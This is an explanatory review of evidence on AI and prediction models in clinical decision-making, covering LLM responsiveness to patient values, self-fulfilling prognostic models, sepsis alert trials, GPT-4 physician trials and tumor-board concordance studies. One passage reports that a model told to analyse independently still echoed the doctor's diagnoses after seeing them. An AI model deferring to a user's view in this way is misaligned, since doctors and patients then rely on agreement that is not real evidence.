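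Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time. The models' ratings changed by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change on a scale with a four-point range, although Basu reports it as 3% to 7%. When the patient's statement implied a direction, the ratings moved that way 62.5% to 100% of the time.

Without any statement from the patient, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models, so in this small test, the hospital's choice of model could change the advice more than the patient's wishes did.

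A modest change in the advice is sometimes enough. One of the patients had chest discomfort, and a doctor might recommend much the same tests whatever the patient said about side effects. No clinician judged how much the advice should have changed, and the models rated themselves.

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average change. Asking it to score each treatment on several criteria raised the share of changes in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but this increase could be due to chance.

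Goldberg and colleagues want AI systems to carry labels that disclose such tendencies, for example toward aggressive treatment or saving money. The labels would help a hospital choose between products. But GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 in the cardiology case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single label for all of medicine could mislead. A label also describes only the system's usual behavior, so the doctor still has to find out what the patient wants.

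### Predicting what a patient wants

Some researchers hope AI can work out a patient's preferences from earlier choices. They use discrete choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a test of GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each had made 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In two of the experiments, GPT-4 had to predict the answers to 20 new questions.

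*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that such predictions were about 70% accurate for average choices in earlier work, and it examines whether GPT-4 can also predict how individuals differ. Guessing would be right half the time. But if 70% of patients preferred the longer-lasting treatment, a program that always predicted that choice would also be 70% accurate. It would be wrong about every patient who wanted something else, and these are the patients a value-flexible system is meant to help.

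Predicting a patient's choice is most tempting when the patient can no longer speak for themselves. Relatives usually try to decide as the patient would have, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes as stressful and often inaccurate. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. A proposed alternative is to train a language model on the patient's messages and other writing, and use it to predict what the patient would choose.

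Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that using a model to predict a patient's wishes from their writing fails either way. If the writing shows what the patient wanted, the family can read it directly, in context. If it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer that reflects what similar people want. The second objection is hard to answer. The first is weaker, because nobody in an emergency can read 20 years of email. Software could find the few relevant messages and show them to the family without predicting what the patient would want.

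### Unstable preferences

All of these proposals assume that the patient has preferences to discover. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of death during or soon after the operation. Radiation was the choice of 18% of people when the figures were given as the chance of surviving, and 44% when the same figures were given as the chance of dying.

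AI advice can also influence what patients choose. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, ran a randomized trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department. The AI-written advice was no worse than clinicians' advice at influencing whether patients wanted resuscitation. Influence is a questionable measure of success here, because patients might simply adopt the view of whoever wrote the advice without coming to understand what resuscitation involves. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, cites evidence that patients may mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy, which makes it more likely that they would adopt its view in this way.

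Preferences also change with time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A questionnaire from two years ago may no longer match what the patient wants.

This is a serious problem for a system that calculates the answer from one stored number per patient. It is a weaker argument for ignoring patients' values, because a fixed cutoff also depends on a ratio of harm to benefit, chosen by someone who won't live with the result.

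The threshold formula can show when the instability matters. At a risk of 20%, the right decision changes only if the patient's ratio of *H* to *B* crosses 1 to 4. A doctor could describe the options once in terms of survival and once in terms of deaths. If the patient's answers imply ratios of 1 to 9 and 1 to 6, the wording has affected them, but treatment is still the right choice. If they imply 1 to 9 and 1 to 2, the patient hasn't settled the question, so the doctor should explain the options again and, if the illness allows, give the patient more time.

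## A prediction model that stays accurate while its use harms patients

The treatment threshold is useful only if the doctor knows how much the treatment would help. Most prediction models instead estimate what will happen to a patient if doctors keep treating people as they did in the past. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that doctors who use such a model to choose treatments can harm patients while the model's accuracy stays the same or improves.

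### A hospital that withholds radiotherapy

In the main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model ranks them lower and doctors stop treating them, even though fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

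In a hypothetical example, the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumors and 100 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises the number who survive a year from 30 to 60 in the fast-growing group, but the number stays at 70 in the slow-growing group with or without it. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts lower survival for the fast-growing group.

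With only two groups, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who were in the slow group, and specificity is the share of deaths that were in the fast group:

- Before the change: (70/130 + 40/70) / 2 = 0.55
- After the change: (70/100 + 70/100) / 2 = 0.70

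| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, fast group | Survivors, slow group | All survivors | Patients treated | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old practice) | 60 | 70 | 130 | 200 | 0.55 |
| Slow group only (the model's use) | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Fast group only | 60 | 70 | 130 | 100 | 0.55 |
| No one | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under the new practice, 30 more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.70. No more patients survive than would without any radiotherapy, and 100 people have side effects with no benefit. The best practice is to treat only the fast group instead, which keeps all 130 survivors with half as much radiotherapy as before. Its AUC is 0.55, so a hospital that judged the two practices by AUC would pick the harmful one.

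Both practices could use the same model with a different rule for acting on it. Similarly, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations in which changing only the decision rule changed which outcomes the same model promoted.

A calibration check would reveal a change at first, because the model predicted 60% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. But the hospital might conclude that the model was outdated and retrain it on the new records. The new model would predict 30%, which is correct for patients who get no radiotherapy. It would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and neither measure would reveal the 30 deaths.

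*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop with ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The cutoff for ECMO is 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO might have improved enough by then to save them, but doctors wouldn't find out because they no longer try it. King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of prediction, connect such loops to a lack of accountability, which leads to a failure to make corrections.

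### What the proof covers

The proof uses a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic in the model, such as fast or slow growth, each have two possible values. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cutoff. The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment changes in this setting. If its results move further from the other group's, the model separates the two more easily and the AUC rises. If they move closer together, the AUC falls. Whether a rise is good news therefore depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

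| Old practice | New practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent score in several other hospitals does not guarantee that using the model will help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing, and advise against relying on the table for new models.

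Their second result concerns calibration. For each group, the change in the outcome is:

Change in outcome = (new treatment rate − old treatment rate) × effect of treatment

For the fast group, the change is (0 − 1) × 30 percentage points, a drop of 30 points. A model that was well calibrated on the old records stays well calibrated only if the change is zero in both groups. For each group, one of the two factors must then be zero, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on that group.

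Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. This is right if the aim was to change the outcome the model predicts. But in the invented hospital, treating only the fast group leaves survival at 60% and 70%, so the model stays calibrated. It also spares 100 people the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them. The theorem does not cover this benefit because it is only about the predicted outcome.

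### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

A treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and without it. In the invented hospital, it is 30 percentage points for the fast group and zero for the slow group. Ranking patients by treatment effect instead of predicted survival moves the fast group ahead of the slow group.

Including each patient's treatment in the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model estimates an 11% risk over five years. If a doctor changes the entry to "no drugs", the estimate falls to 8%. This doesn't mean she should stop taking them. Doctors probably prescribed the drugs to people whose earlier high blood pressure had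 already put them at greater risk, and the model did not include that history.

Leaving treatment out of the model causes other errors. Researchers once hoped that a model could identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had given them intensive care and they had done well. Sending them home could have killed some of them. The model would at least have become less accurate, since more asthma patients would have died than it predicted.

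QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of this problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the study, so some patients may appear to be at low risk because similar people in the study later took the drug.

Some models cannot compare the treatment options. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes of ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it. Adding more treated patients would not help, because their data cannot show how they would have done without ECMO.

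### How often the harm is likely to stay hidden

Harm like that in the radiotherapy example occurs only when doctors withhold a helpful treatment from patients with a poor outlook. They may do so because the treatment is scarce, as ventilators can be in a pandemic, or because they expect it to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. This example shows that doctors use predictions this way, but not that the score has harmed anyone.

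Doctors also use predictions in the opposite way, giving extra treatment to patients at high risk. If the treatment helps everyone, the high-risk patients improve and the AUC falls. A hospital may then abandon a good model. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the blood pressure up, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

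Nobody knows how common either problem is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulations, in which some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) warned in an earlier paper on cancer, *From algorithms to action*, that many published models could cause harm if doctors used them for decisions, and that an official checklist for endorsing models does not guard against this.

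The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* collected responses to the 2025 paper. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics in Edinburgh, said that such models were "not that widely used" in Britain's National Health Service, and that the problem was less serious for diagnostic software. Unlike a diagnosis, which doesn't change what the patient already has, a prediction can change what happens next. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, imagined a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee surgery for patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer sessions and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the prediction.

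Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary risk models. They were answering a different article's claim that any model that ignores cause and effect may be futile or harmful, which they called "overstated and misleading". A model can identify people who do badly under current care, and doctors can offer them extra help that is known to work on average. Their example is a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness, who might then get treatment for substance misuse or help with unstable housing.

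This defense works when the people at highest risk also gain the most. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks whatever a person's risk. It lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points, to 15%, but a 4% risk by only 1 point, to 3%. A doctor who ranked patients by risk would also rank them by benefit. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital took treatment away from the people at highest risk, who would have gained the most.

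### Estimating both outcomes, and testing the decision

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "predictions under interventions", which estimate the patient's outcome for each treatment the doctor is considering. For the fast group, the doctor would see 60% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without it. For the slow group, both figures would be 70%. The doctor and patient could then weigh any gain in survival against the side effects.

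The best data for such estimates come from randomized trials, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Researchers who use ordinary records instead must adjust for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues stress that researchers cannot confirm from the data that they have adjusted for everything. Checking the model is also difficult, because each patient's outcome can be observed with treatment or without it, but not both. The invented hospital could not build such a model from its own records, because it had treated everyone.

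A trial of the model in use avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers randomly assign some hospitals or clinicians to use the model and others to work without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the invented example, researchers who enrolled enough hospitals would find about 100 survivors per 200 patients with the model and 130 per 200 without it. This result would not depend on the AUC or on a correct theory of how radiotherapy works.

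Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatment may have changed. A hospital that can't run one could at least track survival and treatment in each group of patients before and after it introduces a model. That would have revealed the drop from 60% to 30%, although other changes at the hospital can distort such comparisons. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI focuses on predictive performance instead.

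### When an inaccurate tool can help

Conversely, an inaccurate tool might benefit patients. A tool that only prompts someone to look at the patient again can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. The five-step calculation at the start left out this possibility because it assumed that a wrong recommendation helps nobody.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on hospital wards have sepsis that nobody has noticed. An alert catches 10 of them and also flags 98 of the other 980, so 91% of its alarms are false. If nurses check all 108 flagged patients and recognize the sepsis cases, 10 people get treatment sooner. Checking 108 patients at random would find about 2 cases. Even random checks would help some patients, so accuracy isn't strictly necessary for a benefit, but it determines how many patients nurses must check to find each case. If doctors gave antibiotics after every alert without checking,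 98 people would take drugs they didn't need.

The SCREEN trial (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*) tested a simple alert of this kind in five Saudi hospitals. It used a score called qSOFA, which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. According to the review *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, qSOFA was not designed for screening and misses more cases of sepsis than an older set of criteria.

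All wards started with silent alerts, and groups of wards switched to visible ones in random order. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the nurse and doctor to acknowledge each visible alert. Among patients who triggered alerts, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards with visible alerts, compared with 6.8% on wards with silent alerts.

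Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). But Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, points out that the unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The adjustment matters because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without. The benefit may be real, but the estimate depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

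The newsletter Sensible Medicine criticized the published article for not discussing how small the absolute difference was. The trial also counted patients who went home within 90 days as alive, even if they died soon afterwards. After adjustment, some harms were more common with visible alerts, including new dialysis and *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger.

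In a smaller trial of the Epic Sepsis Model, whose accuracy Mirugwe criticized, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients at one American hospital to visible or silent alerts (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the results for the 598 patients who had sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours with silent ones. Patients in the visible-alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the silent-alert group.

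The alert also notified a pharmacist, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the prediction and how much from involving the pharmacist. The model may also have been more accurate in this emergency department than in the hospitals Mirugwe described. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that other studies had tested the score "in isolation", which did not reflect how a team would use it.

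More accurate alerts have not always produced better results. The same review describes a Thai trial of a sepsis model with an AUC of 0.93, in which the median time to antibiotics fell by only 4 minutes, from 50 to 46. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so even a perfect alert could have saved little time. Another review, *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, includes an alert with nearly 100% sensitivity and specificity that did not significantly improve survival, although the reviewers rated the evidence on outcomes as low quality.

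## Language models: from naming the disease to choosing the treatment

A sepsis alert only prompts staff to look at a patient again. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can suggest what the patient has and what to do about it. Stanford-led researchers tested these two tasks in separate randomized trials. Both trials began in November 2023 and used GPT-4, which is several generations older than current models, so their scores are out of date.

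### Two trials of the same chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of the doctors could use their usual references, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

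The second trial covered management, which means deciding on tests, treatment and follow-up. The 92 doctors had an hour for five cases, in which new information arrived in stages. Again, half of them could use GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in Nature Medicine, describes the trial. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, announced the results for Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on February 5, 2025.

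| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with GPT-4 / without it | 25 / 25 | 46 / 46 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 9.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | 8.7 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

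(The scores and times are medians in the diagnosis trial and averages in the management trial.)

In the diagnosis trial, doctors gained little or nothing from using a program that did much better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that the carefully developed prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone may have worked better than the doctors' own questions. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4's 92% score is also a rough figure, since it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

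The doctors in the management trial did benefit, but this doesn't prove that chatbots help more with treatment than with diagnosis. The first trial's confidence interval also includes a gain of 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, notes that the results could differ because of the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the chatbot.

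GPT-4 alone had a smaller advantage over doctors in management than in diagnosis. It scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it in the diagnosis trial (95% confidence interval 2 to 30), but 7.3 points higher in the management trial, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scoring in the management trial also favored long answers. Graders gave points for correct items and took none away for wrong ones, so a doctor who listed more ideas had more chances to score. After adjustment for answer length, the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders also assessed safety and found little difference, with a medium or high likelihood of harm in 12.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 14.3% without it.

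### Points for mentioning the patient's wishes

A case usually has one correct diagnosis, but the right next step can differ between two patients with the same scan. The management trial's researchers give the example of a 2-centimeter nodule in the upper lung, which doctors discover by chance in a hospital patient. A nodule like this has a high chance of being cancer. What to do next depends on the patient and the health system:

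- A patient who is unlikely to come back might need a biopsy before leaving the hospital.
- If the health system can reliably arrange follow-up, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient appointment.
- A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead.
- For a patient with a limited life expectancy, repeat scans might be enough.

The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* shows how graders scored such considerations in one of the five cases. A 72-year-old woman develops brief episodes of atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery. The doctor must decide whether to recommend an anticoagulant, which lowers the risk of stroke but makes bleeding more likely, and whether to send her home with a heart monitor.

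Preference, cost and coverage were worth at most 4 of the case's 23 points. Doctors earned 2 points for naming the patient's preference or tolerance for risk as a factor in the decision about the drug. They could earn up to 2 more for naming factors in the choice of monitor, including its cost and how easily her insurer would approve it.

One doctor, who scored 21, mentioned whether the woman was willing to take an anticoagulant, whether she could pay for a newer one and, if not, whether she would put up with the inconvenience of the alternatives. Another doctor, who scored 8, listed the woman's medical history, activity level, test results and follow-up.

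Doctors could earn the points just by naming a factor. They had no patient to ask, so they didn't have to find out what the woman wanted or change the plan to suit her. A recommendation to start the drug earned 2 points whatever she preferred. The trial therefore measured whether doctors remembered that preferences matter, which is necessary for respecting them but much easier than doing so.

The supplement also includes GPT-4's own answer to this case. It weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding but left out the woman's preference, the cost and the insurance. It also referred to chronic kidney disease, which the case doesn't mention. One answer can't show how GPT-4 usually answered, though. Across the trial, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it on questions that depended on the details of the case (42.4% against 34.9%).

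### Models that respond to the doctor's reasoning

After the first trial, some of the same researchers tried to build a chatbot that doctors would use better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis of a case with the doctor's. The chatbot listed where the two agreed and disagreed, criticized each proposed diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it. Penda Health's tool in Kenya also comments on what the clinician has written.

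In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors took part in the trial, which used the same six cases and scoring as the first diagnosis trial. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 27 saw the model's answers before forming their own, and 43 answered first and then consulted the model. Average scores were 85% for doctors who saw the model's answers first and 82% for those who answered first, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The model alone averaged 87%.

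The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later consulted the model. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit of taking a second look, which they might have gained without the model. The comparison between 85% and 75% is better, because it involves different doctors assigned at random. But the doctors who scored 75% knew they would be able to revise their answers, so they may not have tried as hard the first time.

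Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, since the earlier trial found no clear benefit from plain GPT-4. But the doctors in the newer trial had more experience with chatbots, and no group in it used plain GPT-4 for comparison.

Among doctors who answered before consulting the model, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw its advice, but fell in 8%.

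The model was also less independent than a second opinion should be. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the model's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the model went first, and in 48% when the model had already seen the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. If a doctor asks "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", the model's agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A simple remedy is to have the model write its analysis before it sees the doctor's.

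In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect, but neither the model's standard answer nor its list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy.

Doctors with the model did not outscore the model alone in any of the three trials that used written cases. Written cases give the doctor and the model the same facts, which removes the doctor's main advantage, so these results don't show that the doctor adds nothing. In a clinic, the doctor may know that the patient lives alone, misunderstood the last prescription or is terrified of surgery. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by calling their study "acontextual". A trial would need real patients to show what doctors can add.

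### Tumor boards again

Most studies of language models in cancer care use the same design that hospitals used for Watson, comparing the model's recommendations with a tumor board's decisions. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published from 2023 to 2025, with 3,845 patients in total. Of these studies, 29 made this comparison. In breast cancer alone, agreement ranged from 16% to 94% and was generally lower for older models.

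Only 4 of the 31 studies systematically separated minor disagreements from serious ones. In the others, a slightly different dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment. Only 8 blinded the assessors to whether a recommendation came from the model or the board. Some studies were very small. Another 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, includes several with 10 to 30 cases.

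Newer studies still rely on concordance. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, published in June 2026, states that it measured how well experts thought the models agreed with the board, not whether the treatment was right or helped the patient. In November, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reported that, across 30 cases, the model and the board tended to depart from the guidelines for the same patients. Perhaps both did so because the guidelines didn't fit these patients, but the model and the board could also have recommended different treatments.

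*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 cases of bile duct, pancreatic and related cancers at a South Korean hospital. The models had to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, monitoring and further tests. Their first answers matched the multidisciplinary board's decision in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases.

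The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it 72.0% of the time. That program would be useless because it would never recommend surgery, but it would get a respectable score in a concordance study. Three of the four models matched the board less often than this program would have, and the best, GPT-4o, matched it in one more case.

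When Jo and colleagues submitted the same case again in a new session, Gemini 3 Pro changed its answer 12.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 30.2% of the time. The models' explanations were fluent whether or not the recommendation matched the board's, so a doctor can't judge the advice by how convincing it sounds.

Jo and colleagues gave the models each patient's age, sex, scans, tissue results and blood tests. The paper's list of inputs doesn't include other diseases, performance status, drug coverage or what the patient wanted. It also omits whether the patient had family support, which the researchers did record.

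Other studies covered more of the patient's circumstances. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* recorded comorbidities and found that nearly half of the patients had at least two. It lists comorbidities, advanced disease and rare cancers as possible reasons the model seldom agreed with the board.

Studies mostly mention access to drugs as a caveat. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* warns that the model may suggest treatments that some health systems don't offer. *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer*, a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, notes as background that patients in poorer countries often can't afford or obtain essential cancer drugs. According to Konzmann and colleagues, ChatGPT and the board in the Bosnian study often disagreed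 because the prompt left out things the board knew, such as the patient's frailty or limited local resources.

### A board that could change its mind

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) went beyond concordance and tested whether the models' advice changed the board's decisions. This moves the evaluation from accuracy to the treatment plan on Fryback and Thornbury's levels. They ran two small models on an ordinary laptop in Mainz, Germany, so that patients' data never left the hospital. The board discussed 17 patients as usual, made its decisions and only then saw the models' advice.

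The board changed its recommendation for one patient, after one of the models pointed out a CT finding, unrelated to the main tumor, that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. Board members considered the models' advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other.

The Mainz models received the patient's secondary diagnoses and earlier treatment. The registration form had no listed field for preferences or insurance, although a doctor could have mentioned them under "comments".

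One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in only 10 of the 17 cases. In the other 7, it gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations. Some of those requests may have been unnecessary and others sensible. A concordance score counts a request for missing information as a disagreement, so a model can score higher by guessing.

### Would a current model have avoided Watson's failures?

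A defender of current models could say that Watson's problems are obsolete. Someone had to type each case into Watson, and it could recommend only the treatments its trainers had graded. A current model can read a patient's whole record, take a hospital's formulary into account and ask the patient about anything missing. A doctor can also tell it in plain words that the patient lives three hours away and hates hospitals.

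The best evidence for this view comes from AMIE, a Google research system that talks to patients by text and looks up clinical guidelines before it proposes a plan. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios. Actors played the patients, and each scenario had three visits, so AMIE and the doctors had to adjust their plans as symptoms and test results changed.

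Specialists who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's treatments as appropriate in 87%, 90% and 94% of scenarios at the three visits, compared with 66%, 62% and 71% for the doctors' treatments. AMIE's plans were also more specific about what to prescribe. AMIE used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a system built on a current one might do better.

This is a much harder test than answering questions about a written case, and Watson could not have attempted it. But the scenarios had definitive answers based on British guidelines, which suits a system that looks up guidelines. The doctors worked in Canada and India and may have known those guidelines less well, although they could consult them too. The patients were played by actors, who can answer questions that a confused or frightened patient might not. AMIE and the doctors typed their orders as free text, and no pharmacy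 or insurer had to approve them.

Liévin and colleagues suggest that a clinic in a poorer country could give AMIE different guidelines, or revise them during a drug shortage. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What changes when a model gets more information

Liévin and colleagues tested the effect of access to drug information using 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. The table shows the share of questions that AMIE and the doctors answered correctly with and without reference material.

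| | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, easier questions | 46.6% | 67.4% |
| AMIE, harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors, harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |

The information helped both, but AMIE still got about four in ten of the harder questions wrong. The researchers had selected questions that a Gemini model could answer only with the drug's label, so the test may exaggerate how much AMIE needs references in ordinary use. The references came from American and British collections of drug information. The questions covered how to use medicines correctly, but not whether a particular patient could get them.

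*Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, a 2026 pilot study, found that giving GPT-4 extra medical literature did not increase its agreement with the board. GPT-4 matched the board in 33 of 45 cases, both with and without 41 abstracts from leading publications. The researchers attributed three of the 12 disagreements to incomplete information in the referral, which the abstracts could not have supplied.

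Giving models guidelines has helped somewhat more. In one breast cancer study described by Konzmann and colleagues, Claude 2 was 89% accurate with American guidelines and 86% accurate without them. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a specialized medical model, did without them. Because the two models differ, the study can't show how much of the gap came from the guidelines.

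These experiments added medical knowledge. Researchers who added local rules saw larger gains, as Epstein did with Australian rules and Baek and colleagues with Korean reimbursement criteria. Adding the patient's own wishes had a modest effect in Basu's small test.

Better models are also likely to make fewer errors with facts they already have. In Mainz, the small models sometimes failed to use earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents, and a larger model might not have. Future systems will not necessarily repeat the errors about frailty and drug interactions that Watson or a 2024 chatbot made.

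### Facts nobody recorded

No model can use a fact it doesn't have, however well it reasons. Suppose 100 patients have the lung nodule described earlier. An outpatient biopsy is best for 60 of them. Another 15 would miss the appointment and need the biopsy before they go home, 15 would refuse a biopsy but accept a PET scan, and 10 have such a short life expectancy that repeat scans are enough.

| Facts available to the system | Most patients it can expect to give the right plan |
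|---|---|
| The scan | 60 |
| The scan and the patient's life expectancy | 70 |
| These, and whether the patient would accept a biopsy | 85 |
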